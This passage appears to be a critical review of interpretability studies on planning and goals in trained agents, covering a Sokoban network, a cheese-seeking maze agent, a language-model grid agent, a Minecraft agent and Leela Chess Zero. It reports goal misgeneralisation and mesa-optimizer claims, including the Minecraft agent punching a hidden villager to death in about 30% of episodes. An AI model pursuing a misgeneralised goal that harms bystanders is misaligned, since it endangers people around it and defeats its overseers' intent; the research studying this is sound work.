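 1   @ . . .              1   . . . .
 2   . b . .              2   . ↓ . .
 3   . . # #              3   . ↓ # #
 4   . . . x              4   . → → x
```

Pushing the box right leads to D2, where it gets stuck. The solution is to push it down twice and then right twice. In simplified form, the network finds it as follows:

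1. It starts at both ends. Kernels that respond to the box activate the down and right channels at B2. Kernels that respond to the target activate the right channel at C4, since a push to the right from there would land on the target.
2. It extends the routes. Other kernels, which Taufeeque and colleagues call plan extension kernels, pass activation along a channel's direction, one square at a time. The down channel becomes active at B3, and the right channel at C2 and then D2. Backward versions of these kernels extend the segment at C4 back to B4.
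3. It turns corners. Weaker kernels pass activation between channels, so "down from B3" activates "right from B4". This joins the route from the box to the route from the target. Because the turning kernels are weaker, the network prefers to go straight on where it can.
4. It stops at obstacles. Walls and targets produce negative activation, which keeps the routes from running through them.
5. It backtracks. The route to the right can go no further than D2. Negative activation there spreads back through the extension kernels to C2 and B2, and erases the route. The downward route also meets a wall, below B4, but the segment from the target keeps it active.
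6. It picks a direction. Channels for different directions suppress each other at the same square. At B2, down is now stronger than right, so it switches right off. The researchers call this a winner-takes-all mechanism.

In the real network these steps overlap, and several channels represent each direction. Some channels cover roughly the next 10 moves and others the next 10 to 50, so the network can store a later push from a square even when another box has to cross that square first.

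Other channels turn the box's route into moves for the agent, which must reach B1 before it can push the box down. One group selects the next move at the agent's square, and another spreads that move over the whole grid, where the network's final layers read it.

The extension kernels and negative activations are much better evidence that the network works through consequences than the pictures of growing arrows are. The kernels encode where a box ends up after a push, and the negative activations mark impossible pushes. Together they do part of what a model of the game would do, and the network uses them to build the plan.

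### Testing the account

Taufeeque and colleagues classed 59 of the network's 96 channels as path channels. To test whether these hold the plan from one move to the next, they erased what the channels had stored at the previous move and let the network recompute them from the current board and the remaining channels. The solve rate on medium-difficulty levels fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. To control for the difference in group size, they also erased a random 37 of the path channels, and the solve rate fell by 41.3%.

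That control matches the number of channels but not the amount of activation removed. The result also concerns only memory. The 37 other channels include those that hold the next move, which the network can recompute each time, so a small drop does not mean they are unimportant.

The team then tried to make the agent take a different move by changing the channels' values, across 10,000 moves. The table compares the success rates with the more generous scores for probes from the 2024 study.

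| What the researchers changed | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Channels that spread the next move over the grid | 99.7% |
| Channels that hold the next move at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box- and agent-movement channels | 88.1% |
| Box-movement channels only | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels only | 53.2% |
| Probe for box movement | 82.5% |
| Probe for agent movement | 20.7% |

The highest scores are the least informative about planning, because any controller that picks moves must have something near its output that determines the next move. The 86.3% for box movement is more informative, but it is only slightly higher than the probe's 82.5%, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that probes score lower because they also pick up channels that only correlate with the plan. That may be right, but the gap is large only for agent movement. The agent-movement channels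 may score low because they matter only when the agent is not pushing a box, and the test included moves where it was.

To test backtracking, the researchers searched 512 levels for moments when part of a plan lost more than half its activation in one step, just after the activation at a neighbouring square had turned negative. They then made that negative activation positive. If negative activation causes the pruning, that part of the plan should survive. It survived in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones. The researchers attribute the lower figure to other roles of negative values in short-term channels, which also help to choose between directions and avoid traps. They expect that filtering out those cases would raise the figure, but they did not do this.

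The winner-takes-all mechanism was tested on a level built with two equally good routes. Normally one route soon suppresses the other. When the kernels between the two directions were set to zero, both routes stayed active. This demonstrates the mechanism clearly, though only on one level.

A good explanation should also predict how to fix a failure. The original network solves one 20 by 20 level with a long route but fails on 30 by 30 and 40 by 40 versions. Its final layers accept only 10 by 10 boards, so it needs a substitute for them on larger ones. The researchers saw that the activations faded as the plan got longer, which suggested that the kernels were too weak for such distances. Strengthening the kernels let the network solve the 40 by 40 level without further training.

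In the main text, Taufeeque and colleagues say they multiplied the extension kernels by 1.4, but in the appendix they credit the success to a factor of 1.2 and show the plan stuck in a loop on a 40 by 40 level at 1.4. They also strengthened a broader set of kernels, those that update the network's memory, and report that other choices, such as strengthening only the path channels' kernels, did not work as well. The experiment supports the diagnosis that plans fade with distance, but it is weaker evidence that the extension kernels alone are responsible.

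### Does the network compare plans?

Many people would expect a planner to search, which Taufeeque and colleagues defined in their 2024 study as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that their network does not search. They could not find a representation of each plan's value, and the thinking time a level needed did not track the work done by A*, a standard search algorithm.

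The later study of the weights complicates that conclusion. It found competing routes that are active at the same time and a mechanism that selects between them by comparing the strength of their activations, which might serve as a value. To see what this strength measures, the team set up a level with two routes to the target, one of 13 squares and one of 7. They gave the network a head start on both, leaving each two squares short of completion. The network chose the longer route. When the longer route was three squares short and the shorter one still two, it chose the shorter.

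The network seems to favour a route that connects early and strongly, rather than counting steps and choosing the smaller number. Because plans grow one square at a time, that route is usually the shorter one. The procedure checks whether a route is possible and tends to find a short one, but it does not estimate the reward each route would earn, although the training reward penalises every step. Whether this is search depends on whether checking that a route is possible counts as evaluating it.

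Taufeeque and colleagues write that the network settles whether agentic "mesa-optimizers" exist, meaning trained agents that pursue a goal of their own through internal reasoning. In *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, the slides for a talk on the work, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues call the network a "concrete example" of one but credit it with only "sort of a value function". The experiments support "sort of a value function" better than "concrete example". They reveal a process that connects boxes to targets, but this process is an optimiser only if "connects first" counts as a standard by which the network ranks plans.

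### What the account leaves out

Taufeeque and colleagues could not find a clear meaning for 21 of the 96 channels, and 29 of the 59 path channels combine several directions. The extension kernels look neat when averaged, but most individual kernels do not match the ideal pattern. The account also leaves some behaviour unexplained. The agent sometimes switches between boxes partway through to save steps, and nobody knows how it decides when to switch. Small changes that should not matter, such as moving the agent by one square, can change which plan it picks.

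The researchers studied one network closely and checked four others, which they had trained separately with the same architecture on the same game. An automatic method labelled the channels by how well they predicted future moves. It found long- and short-term path channels and similar extension kernels in all four, and the winner-takes-all pattern in most of the networks. But the method scored only 73.7% against the hand-made labels for box and agent channels, and the researchers checked predictions and weights without repeating the interventions. The results make it unlikely that the structure was a fluke of one training run, but they do not confirm every step of the account.

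There is less evidence beyond this architecture. Bush and colleagues found signs of similar plans in a ResNet, a network with no memory between moves, where the plan seems to develop from layer to layer. They also tried Mini PacMan, a maze game with ghosts. At first, they found little when they probed for the agent's future route. After some experimentation, they got better results by probing only for which squares the agent would visit in the next 16 steps. They call these results very preliminary, and having searched for a concept that worked weakens the evidence further.

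### "Can learn to plan" or "planning-like algorithm"?

Bush and colleagues write that model-free agents "can learn to plan". In the abstract of their 2026 conference paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues write that they "partially" reverse-engineered a "planning-like algorithm". The table shows what each study contributes to the four parts of the claim.

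| Study | Represents later moves | Works through consequences | Drives action | Changes when the plan fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guez and colleagues | Not tested | Indirect: more time helps | Not tested | Not tested |
| Taufeeque and colleagues, 2024 | Yes, up to 50 steps ahead | Indirect: plans improve with time | Yes for boxes, weakly for the agent's own moves | Some examples |
| Bush and colleagues | Yes | Suggestive examples | Yes, on handmade levels | Yes in examples with added walls |
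| Taufeeque and colleagues, 2025 | Yes, in identified channels | Yes, in part, from the weights | Yes | Yes, with a tested mechanism |

One network that plans is enough to make it true that model-free agents "can learn to plan." Bush and colleagues do not claim that such agents generally plan, though readers may take the phrase that way. They say it remains an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. Their definition of planning also requires the agent to evaluate plans by predicting their consequences, and they had the least evidence for that part.

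The study of the weights has better evidence on this point, yet its abstract uses the more cautious phrase. "Partially" is accurate and useful, but "planning-like" is safe and vague. A reader cannot tell whether the controller lacks the comparison of plans by value or a full model of the game, or whether the researchers just lacked confidence.

A longer sentence would be more informative: "This Sokoban network stores upcoming box pushes, extends and prunes them using learned information about which pushes are possible, and acts on the result." Experiments support each part of that sentence, and someone who thinks planning requires comparing plans by their value can accept it without agreeing that the network plans.

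## What would show that a controller has a goal?

The Sokoban network can work out a route from a box to a target, but a controller could use the same ability to reach the wrong place. Saying that a controller has a goal implies predictions about how it will behave in situations nobody has tried. If an agent's goal is to reach a piece of cheese in a maze, it should follow the cheese when someone moves it, find another way when a wall blocks its path, and pass up other attractions to get there. Philosophers disagree about whether having a goal involves anything more than fitting such predictions.

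### A useful description or an internal state?

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) contrasts two views of beliefs and desires. Realists think having a particular belief is like having a particular virus, an internal fact that observers can only make educated guesses about. Interpretationists think it is more like having style, so whether someone has a particular belief depends on what the questioner is interested in.

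Dennett tries to keep part of each view. His "intentional stance" is a method of predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and expecting it to act accordingly. If this works reliably and in many situations, then for Dennett the system really has those beliefs and desires. An observer can choose whether to adopt the stance, but how well it predicts behaviour is an objective fact.

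This seems to count too many things as having goals. A lectern does exactly what it would do if it wanted to stay at the centre of the civilised world, though Dennett rules it out because that description predicts nothing we didn't already know. A thermostat is a harder case. We can describe it as wanting a warmer room, but the same device attached to a water tank would regulate the water, so nothing in it is specifically about rooms. If engineers gave it vision, some knowledge of geography and a choice of fuel suppliers, it would suit fewer and fewer other jobs, until in practice only one description fitted. So even on Dennett's view, versatile behaviour limits what can be going on inside. Dennett has also put the point more sceptically. *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, by Fodor and Lepore, quotes his 1987 sketch of an emerging consensus in which "strictly speaking,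 ontologically speaking, there are no such things as beliefs", although talk of them is practically indispensable.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a measure. Given a utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome, it measures how well we can predict a controller's choices by assuming that the controller is optimising that function. A mouse that moves at random gets the lowest score for pursuing cheese, and one that always takes the single best turn gets the highest.

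Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such score measures an objective property. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese or just relief from hunger, and its behaviour may fit all three. They also object to looking for goals inside the controller, as Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to do with classifiers trained on activations. Two networks could pursue cheese through different mechanisms, so a classifier that works on one may fail on the other. The goal may also lie partly outside the controller. For example, a mouse that has only learned to look for something yellow will still find the cheese if nothing else in the maze is yellow.

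Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then tried to tell from the weights which task each had learned. Their classifiers did no better than chance. This is a weak test of the internal view, because researchers usually probe activations rather than raw weights. Raw weights are hard to compare across networks, since reordering a network's hidden units changes the arrangement of its weights but not what it does.

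Their objections count more against a general-purpose goal detector than against a claim about one network, since a researcher can vary the cheese and report which changes matter. Ramanauskas and Şimşek did this in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* for the maze agents that had seemed to prefer a yellow gem to a red line. They trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified maze and ran more than 10 million episodes. They concluded that the agents had learned to detect the goal object through one colour channel of the image and that the choice of channel was arbitrary, which makes "prefers yellow" too broad a description.

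Behavioural evidence is enough to predict what a controller will do in familiar conditions. Researchers examine its internals in the hope of distinguishing goals that lead to the same moves, such as reaching the coin and reaching the wall in CoinRun, before the controller reaches a level where those goals conflict.

### Cheese or the top-right corner?

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to do this in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. They studied a network with 3.5 million parameters that Langosco and colleagues had trained to reach cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5 by 5 region at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right instead, which is a case of goal misgeneralisation.

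The team first tried to predict the choice without looking at the agent's internals. They ran the agent in 10,000 mazes and kept 5,239 in which the cheese lay outside the top-right region and the agent had to choose, at a "decision square", between the path to the cheese and the path to the corner. Always guessing that the agent would reach the cheese was right 71.4% of the time. A logistic regression using three distances was right for 82.4% of held-out mazes. The agent was less likely to reach the cheese when the cheese was far from the top-right corner, many steps from the decision square, or far from the decision square in a straight line.

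The effect of straight-line distance is odd, because the agent cannot walk through walls and should care only about the number of steps. Mini and colleagues infer that seeing cheese nearby triggers the agent's pursuit of it. The evidence for this is thin, though it may be right. The two distances from the decision square are strongly correlated, and leaving out the straight-line one lowers the regression's accuracy only to 81.7%. Distance from the corner matters most, since accuracy falls to 75.9% without it. The team also fitted the regression to 13 networks trained with cheese regions of different sizes. The other two distances discouraged cheese-seeking in all 13, but the straight-line distance had no weight in three networks and the opposite effect in one.

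### Eleven channels that track the cheese

The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations laid out like the maze. The team looked at pictures of the channels and found 11 that were active where the cheese was.

To test whether these channels affect the agent only through the cheese's position, the team used a form of causal scrubbing, replacing the channels' activations with those from another maze. If the hypothesis is right, this should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, but should often change the agent's choice when it is not. Across 200 mazes, the replacement changed the most likely move at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese's position differed and in 11% when it was the same. The same-position condition is a good matched control because the walls change in both conditions and only the cheese's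 position separates them. Because the figure was 11% rather than zero, the channels must also carry something else that affects the agent.

The result looks weaker on a second measure, the average change in the agent's action probabilities over all open squares of 30 mazes. For the 11 channels, the change was 1.26% with cheese at a random position and 0.88% with cheese at the same position. For 11 other channels picked at random, it was 0.54% and 0.60%. So the cheese's position made a difference only for the original 11, but about 70% of their effect remained when the position stayed the same. Mini and colleagues had expected a clearer result. They point out that averaging over every square can hide large changes at a few important ones, and that they may have picked channels with an unusually large influence on the agent overall.

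The team then tried to redirect the agent by setting one of the layer's 32,768 activations, in channel 55, to +5.5. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze instead of the real cheese. At other times it did not go there, just as it sometimes does not go to real cheese.

To measure how well this worked, they removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn, and calculated the probability that the agent would take the shortest path there. Because long paths are less probable than short ones, they averaged over the $t$ steps:

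$$P_{path}=\Big(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1}\pi(a_i\mid s_i)\Big)^{1/t},$$

where $\pi(a_i\mid s_i)$ is the probability of the right move at step $i$. In 13 by 13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. These are not success rates. An agent with a 0.647 chance of the right move at every step would complete a direct ten-step path only 1.3% of the time, though it could still arrive by a longer route. Squares far from the agent's usual route to the corner were the hardest to target.

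Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has other cheese-tracking circuits that they did not find. They are probably right, since real cheese can affect every channel and the edits changed at most 11. But the edits also only crudely imitated what cheese does to those 11. A better comparison would replace the channels' activations with the ones they naturally have in a maze with cheese on the target square. If placing real cheese there still worked better, the difference would be due to parts of the mechanism outside the 11 channels.

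### Several goals, or a map with cheese on it?

Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues "multiple, context-dependent goals". This is more accurate than "it wants cheese", which gives the wrong prediction in more than a quarter of the mazes where the agent has to choose. "It has learned to go to the corner" is no more accurate. In training, the cheese could be on any open square of the top-right region, so going to the corner would often have earned no reward.

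The team found that they could influence the two tendencies separately. They subtracted the network's activations in a maze without cheese from those in the same maze with cheese, and called the difference a "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector while the agent ran made it much less likely to head for the cheese. Adding a second vector, derived from a maze altered to have an open path to the extreme top right, made the agent more likely to go there. Using both together produced both effects. But adding the cheese vector did not increase cheese-seeking, and subtracting the corner vector did not reduce corner-seeking, so the vectors don't simply control how strongly the agent pursues each target.

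*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, a follow-up on the same network, examined the last convolutional layer. Many of its channels seem to represent a direction of movement. Following them leads to the cheese when it is in the top-right region, but often leads to the top right even when the cheese is elsewhere. According to the paper, components add weight to one move or the other, and the agent makes the move with the larger total.

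It is less clear that these tendencies are two goals. An agent with one goal that gave some value to cheese, some to the corner and less to anything far away might make much the same choices. Dennett expected cases like this, in which two descriptions predict about equally well and there is no further fact about which is right. Knowing when the agent goes to the cheese and when it goes to the corner is more informative than knowing how many goals it has.

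A reader of the team's blog post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, asked why the team treated channel 55 as part of a motivation to seek cheese rather than as a belief about where the cheese is. If someone moves the treasure on a treasure hunter's map, the hunter will dig in a different place but still want treasure. The cheese vector supports the belief interpretation. Subtracting it usually had the same effect as removing the cheese from the image, and a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was in nearly the same place.

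The team replied that any motivation must consist of parts that are not motivations, and that the channel belongs to a circuit that draws the agent to the cheese. That is reasonable, but it makes the channel at most one part of the goal. The team also wrote that they did not yet understand how the rest of the network uses any of these channels. A more direct test of the goal would leave the cheese's position alone and change how the agent responds to it, for example by making the agent avoid cheese that it still tracks.

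For now, the evidence supports a claim like this: "In unfamiliar mazes, this network is more likely to go to the cheese when the cheese is near the agent's path and the top-right corner, and at least 11 channels help carry information about the cheese's position that the network uses to choose its moves."

### A language model looking for a square

An agent that fails to reach a place may not be aiming for it, or it may be wrong about where the place is. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, try to separate these explanations in an agent built on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They gave the model a grid as text and told it to reach the goal square in as few steps as possible. It reasoned briefly and then chose one move at a time.

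The researchers compared the agent's moves with optimal play. It moved optimally 97.3% of the time on 7 by 7 grids and 78.7% on 15 by 15 grids. Wall density mattered more than grid size, with 100% of moves optimal on open grids and 66.6% in the densest mazes. The researchers then reflected, rotated or transposed the grids, or swapped the start and the goal, none of which changes the difficulty. Across 300 pairs of grids they found no significant differences, and the estimated effects were small. This is good evidence that the agent was not just following a habit such as moving right.

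A useless key did affect the agent's behaviour. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was a key but no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its few wasted moves were towards the key. In grids with two equally short paths, one of which had a key on it, it collected the key 67.3% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games. But the prompt for these tests also explained at length how keys open doors, whether or not the grid had a door, and that might be enough to make the agent go for keys. Running the tests without that explanation would help check this. A better baseline for the 67.3% would be how often the agent takes the same path when there is no key on it.

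Next, the researchers trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations just before it started reasoning. A small neural network identified about 70% of the squares correctly. On 11 by 11 grids it identified 75.7%, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. It placed the goal less than two squares off on average, even on the largest grids, but its predictions for walls were much less precise. Accuracy fell from 75% to 60% when the probes used activations from after the reasoning.

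Arghal and colleagues used the reconstructed grids to check whether the agent's moves were optimal on its own apparent map. On average, 82.5% of its moves were, as were 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid. They conclude that many of the failures came from an inaccurate map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

However, the agent's moves fitted the real grid slightly better, at about 87%, so some errors in the map probably come from the probe rather than the model. A wrong move also has a fair chance of being right on any slightly altered grid, because there are only four moves and often two of them are optimal. To show that the decoded map explains the mistakes, the researchers would need to compare it with maps containing the same amount of random error.

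Another probe tried to predict the next ten moves at once. It got the next move right 66.5% of the time using activations from after reasoning, compared with 41.5% using those from before. The activations from before reasoning were better for predicting the first five moves together, but accuracy was only 7.3%. Arghal and colleagues take this as a sign that reasoning shifts the model from a rough long-term plan to the next action. Both results beat random guessing, which would get five moves right 0.1% of the time, but so would a guesser who knew that paths often continue in a straight line.

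### Did anyone intervene on the maps and plans?

In an appendix, the researchers tested some of this by intervention, with mostly negative results. They made pairs of 7 by 7 grids that differed in the location of the agent or the goal, so that no move was optimal in both, and copied activations from one run into the other. Copying a single layer's activations never changed the move in 456 attempts, which covered three layers and included the positions in the text where the probes had found the maps and plans.

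Copying all the layers at once did change the move. When both grids required the same move, copying left it unchanged in all 144 cases, so the procedure did not simply disrupt the model. According to the main text, copying all layers worked only at the description of the grid and at the position just before the answer, but according to the appendix it always worked. Success at either place is little evidence about the decoded map. Replacing every layer at the grid description is close to showing the model a different grid, and replacing every layer just before the answer may only copy a decision the model has already made.

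The maps and plans can therefore be decoded, but nobody has shown that the model uses them. It may still do so, because a transformer can look back at the grid description and recover information that a single-layer edit has changed. Arghal and colleagues call the causal link an open challenge. Their results support the claims that this agent's moves track the goal square across many layouts and that a probe can roughly locate the square from its activations, but not yet the claim that a represented goal drives the moves.

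### The villager under the leaves

*Interpretability in Action* (Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent making a more alarming mistake about its target. The agent, VPT, has 250 million parameters and learned to play Minecraft from 70,000 hours of video, then from rewards for working towards a diamond pickaxe. It normally starts by chopping down the nearest tree. The researchers put a villager in brown clothes under leaves and logs, with invisible barriers to keep it still. In roughly 30% of episodes, the agent punched the villager to death, which takes about 20 punches.

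They found this by staging scenes, not by looking inside the network. They knew that image-recognition networks often rely on misleading cues and guessed that a brown figure under leaves might pass for a tree trunk. The internal evidence helps a little to explain why. Saliency maps, which estimate how strongly each pixel affects the output, suggest that from a distance the agent responds more to a tree's leaves than to its trunk. If so, the leaves could lead the agent to target the villager before getting close.

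A search for the responsible components was less successful. Jucys and colleagues replayed a 300-frame recording and, for each frame, set each of 8,192 attention outputs to zero in turn. Zeroing a single output changed the probability of attacking only when the agent was already uncertain, not when the probability was close to 0% or 100%. They also tried letting the agent attack only when it was at least 99% certain. In a preliminary run, it left the villager alone and still chopped down a tree, but it later got stuck trying to dig through grass.

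Jucys and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, but the agent may have been pursuing its usual goal, wood, and misidentified the villager. There were also real logs above the villager, and in the recorded episode the agent punched the villager for about three seconds before looking up to chop them, so the villager might have been partly an obstacle. Changing the villager's clothes, the leaves and the logs one at a time would help separate these explanations. This evidence comes from one trained version of VPT, and the researchers think it likely that retraining from a different random starting point could produce an agent that treats the villager differently.

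## Does finding a mechanism settle what the controller will do?

In the grid-world and Minecraft studies, researchers had little internal evidence to explain the behaviour they saw. In chess, researchers found a mechanism first and later discovered that the network often chooses moves that conflict with it.

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess engine that combines a neural network with a search program, which tries out possible lines of play. The studies below mostly switch off the search and use only the network. Given a board position, the network assigns a probability to every legal move, and it plays well enough to reach a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and a separate vector for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine what it stores at a particular square.

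### Evidence that the network looks ahead

For *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) wanted positions that are hard to judge at a glance. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best line. They discarded puzzles that a weaker version of Leela could solve, then those that the full network got wrong, which left about 22,500. In one of them, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a black pawn takes it, and White's rook checkmates on h4. If the network looks ahead, information about the follow-up (here, the rook move) should affect its choice of the first move.

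To test this, the team made a slightly altered copy of each board, for example with one piece added or removed. They chose alterations that changed Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network, then copied activations from Leela's run on the altered board into its run on the original, one square at a time. Doing this in layer 10 at the square where the follow-up lands reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. The largest effect on each board among the squares with no obvious role averaged 0.55.

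They also found an attention head, L12H12, that often carries information from the follow-up's landing square to the first move's landing square. Setting that one attention weight to zero reduced the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together. Other heads follow the way particular pieces move. When the team stopped each piece type's heads from passing on information from the square where that piece would land, the log-odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles with longer lines. This is the best evidence that the network computes what the follow-up would achieve. A probe also predicted the follow-up's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a network with random weights.

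Jenner and colleagues claim that Leela looks ahead in certain difficult positions, and leave open whether it compares several lines. Their filtering also favoured sacrifices. The opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move in 83% of the selected puzzles, up from 47% before filtering, and the results were weaker in the other selected puzzles. The blog post presenting the paper omits the restriction to certain positions, saying that "the network considers future moves to decide on its current one."

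Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves of a line, which are the player's own third and fourth moves. Probes could still detect the seventh move, but with low accuracy. The effects depended heavily on the type of position. L12H12 mattered most when the opponent captured on the square the player had just moved to. It also mattered more when the line ended in checkmate.

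Cruz also collected 609 puzzles in which Leela gave roughly equal probability to two good first moves. Disrupting the follow-up square of one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line, as we would expect if it weighs both. But Cruz could not determine whether this is planning or sophisticated pattern matching. The network might have learned patterns that span several moves, such as "this sacrifice works when a rook can reach that file," and the follow-up square would matter for such a pattern too.

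### Right answers that disappear

Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that Leela solved, so their results provide little evidence about what happens when it fails. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examines the failures.

The researchers first needed a way to read out a move from each layer. Normally, an output head turns the last layer's activations into move probabilities. To read out an earlier layer, they set everything the later layers would add to zero, kept the steps that rescale the activations, and passed the result to the same output head. This is a version of the logit lens method. In a tournament between the resulting players, Elo ratings rose from 351 at the input to 1670 at the next-to-last layer and 2268 for the full network.

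The team then searched for what they call forgotten puzzles, where the correct first move is the top choice at some layer but not at the output. They used Jenner's filters for difficulty and also required the full network to give each of the player's remaining moves a probability above 50% once the correct earlier moves had been played. They found 8,648 such puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved.

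The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% the network plays a quiet move instead. Nearly half of the puzzles end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two, where looking ahead to the follow-up should be enough to solve them.

### Is look-ahead still working in these positions?

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests on the forgotten puzzles and found similar patterns with somewhat smaller effects. The probe was 79% accurate, compared with 90% on solved puzzles, but the researchers had to supply the correct first move's destination because the network does not choose that move.

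They also checked how often look-ahead was present and how often it was needed. They counted it as present if disrupting the follow-up square had a larger effect than 95% of disruptions to random squares. This was true of 85.9% of the puzzles they could test. In 2,068 of these, the correct move was still the top choice at the next-to-last layer. Zeroing the single weight in L12H12 changed the top choice in 29.9% of those cases, compared with 9.8% for zeroing all the head's other weights. Zeroing the matching weight in a second head as well raised the figure to 44.4%, compared with 7.5% for a similar control with both heads.

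So look-ahead contributes to the right answer in many forgotten puzzles. The researchers' conclusion that it "operates normally" is harder to support. In more than half of the 2,068 cases, the correct move was still ranked first after both cuts. The information may have travelled by another route, as they suggest, or a simpler rule may have found the move. About three quarters of the solutions begin with a check, and a similar share with a capture, so a layer that simply favours checks and captures will find some of the correct moves by chance.

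Saying that the network has solved these puzzles internally also goes too far. Leela's second output, the value head, estimates the chances of a win, draw or loss. On forgotten puzzles, it gives an average win probability of only 21.6% before the correct move and 75.6% after someone plays that move for the network. The table compares the two sets.

| | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|
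| Correct move is top choice at the next-to-last layer | 43.7% | 76.7% |
| Median probability of the correct move at the next-to-last layer | 26.2% | 46.9% |
| Median probability of the correct move at the output | 15.9% | 79.5% |
| Average estimated chance of winning, before the move | 21.6% | 63.0% |
| Average estimated chance of winning, after the correct move | 75.6% | 88.6% |

### Why does the network drop the right move?

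Sandmann and colleagues propose that Leela has learned a preference for safe play, which serves it well in ordinary games but outweighs look-ahead when the winning move is risky. To measure such preferences, they used formulas from an older chess engine, Stockfish 8, that score features of a position such as king safety or threats. If $c$ is one of these scores, $s$ is the current position, $s_m$ is the position after move $m$, and $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability that layer $\ell$ gives the move, the layer's preference is

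$$\Delta c_\ell=\sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\big[c(s_m)-c(s)\big].$$

In 10,000 positions from computer games, the late layers increasingly favoured moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

The researchers then steered the network against this tendency. They worked out which change to the activations would most increase the network's preference for reducing threats, and pushed the next-to-last layer's activations the opposite way. They chose the strength of this push on a general set of 10,000 puzzles. The steered network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles outside that set.

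That figure could not reveal any harm from steering, because the network gets every forgotten puzzle wrong without it. The general set is a fairer test. There, steering led the network to solve 519 puzzles it had previously failed and to fail 129 it had previously solved. When the team chose settings on one half of the puzzles and tested them on the other, the share solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. Steering in random directions had a much smaller effect, so the improvement does not come from just any disturbance to the network.

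But the steering may do more than remove an obstacle. In the general set, the steered network solved 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles and also 34.4% of those that no layer had solved, where there was no right answer to restore. So some of the gain probably comes from making the network more aggressive, which helps because puzzle solutions are usually aggressive. The gap between 62.4% and 34.4% supports the researchers' explanation better than the 71.7% does, though the forgotten puzzles may have been closer to being solved already.

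The steering may also just promote captures, checks and sacrifices, whatever their risk. The solution begins with one of these moves in 98.3% of forgotten puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues found that chess concepts which distinguish such moves well tended to work better for steering, with a correlation of 0.45 for recovering forgotten puzzles. Three of their four safety concepts still worked clearly better than this relationship predicts, but the fourth, the player's own king safety, worked only slightly better. Move type is therefore part of the explanation but probably not all of it.

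The output head normally receives activations that have passed through every layer, so an earlier layer's "preferred move" is partly the researchers' construction, and the disappearing answers could be an artefact of the read-out. The researchers tried a different treatment of the constants that later layers add, which left the set of forgotten puzzles nearly unchanged, and they found forgotten puzzles in four other Leela networks. These checks make a technical error unlikely, but they don't show that an intermediate read-out is a decision, since it could also be a running total with some considerations still missing.

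The researchers chose "forgotten" puzzles, where an earlier layer is right and the output is wrong, which guarantees that the later layers look harmful. The last layer moves the correct move out of first place in about 3,800 of these puzzles, but it moves the correct move into first place in about 5,500 of the solved ones. The comparison is rough because the forgotten puzzles went through an extra filter, but the last layer clearly helps in many puzzles.

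We have better evidence about where the network loses the right move. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, that move is still the top choice after the last layer's attention step, so the feed-forward step that follows must remove it. Steering towards attacks on the opponent's king as early as layer 2 recovered 240 forgotten puzzles in the general set. In these puzzles, the middle layers' read-outs barely changed, and about three quarters of the improvement appeared in the last layer. We would expect this if steering weakens a late preference rather than helping the network find the move.

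The researchers also ruled out that the safer move was the training target. Leela's network learns to imitate the results of its search program, so they ran that search on the forgotten puzzles with the original training settings. The search favoured the correct move in 99.4% of the puzzles. The network therefore fails to match its training target in these positions, probably because similar positions were rare in training.

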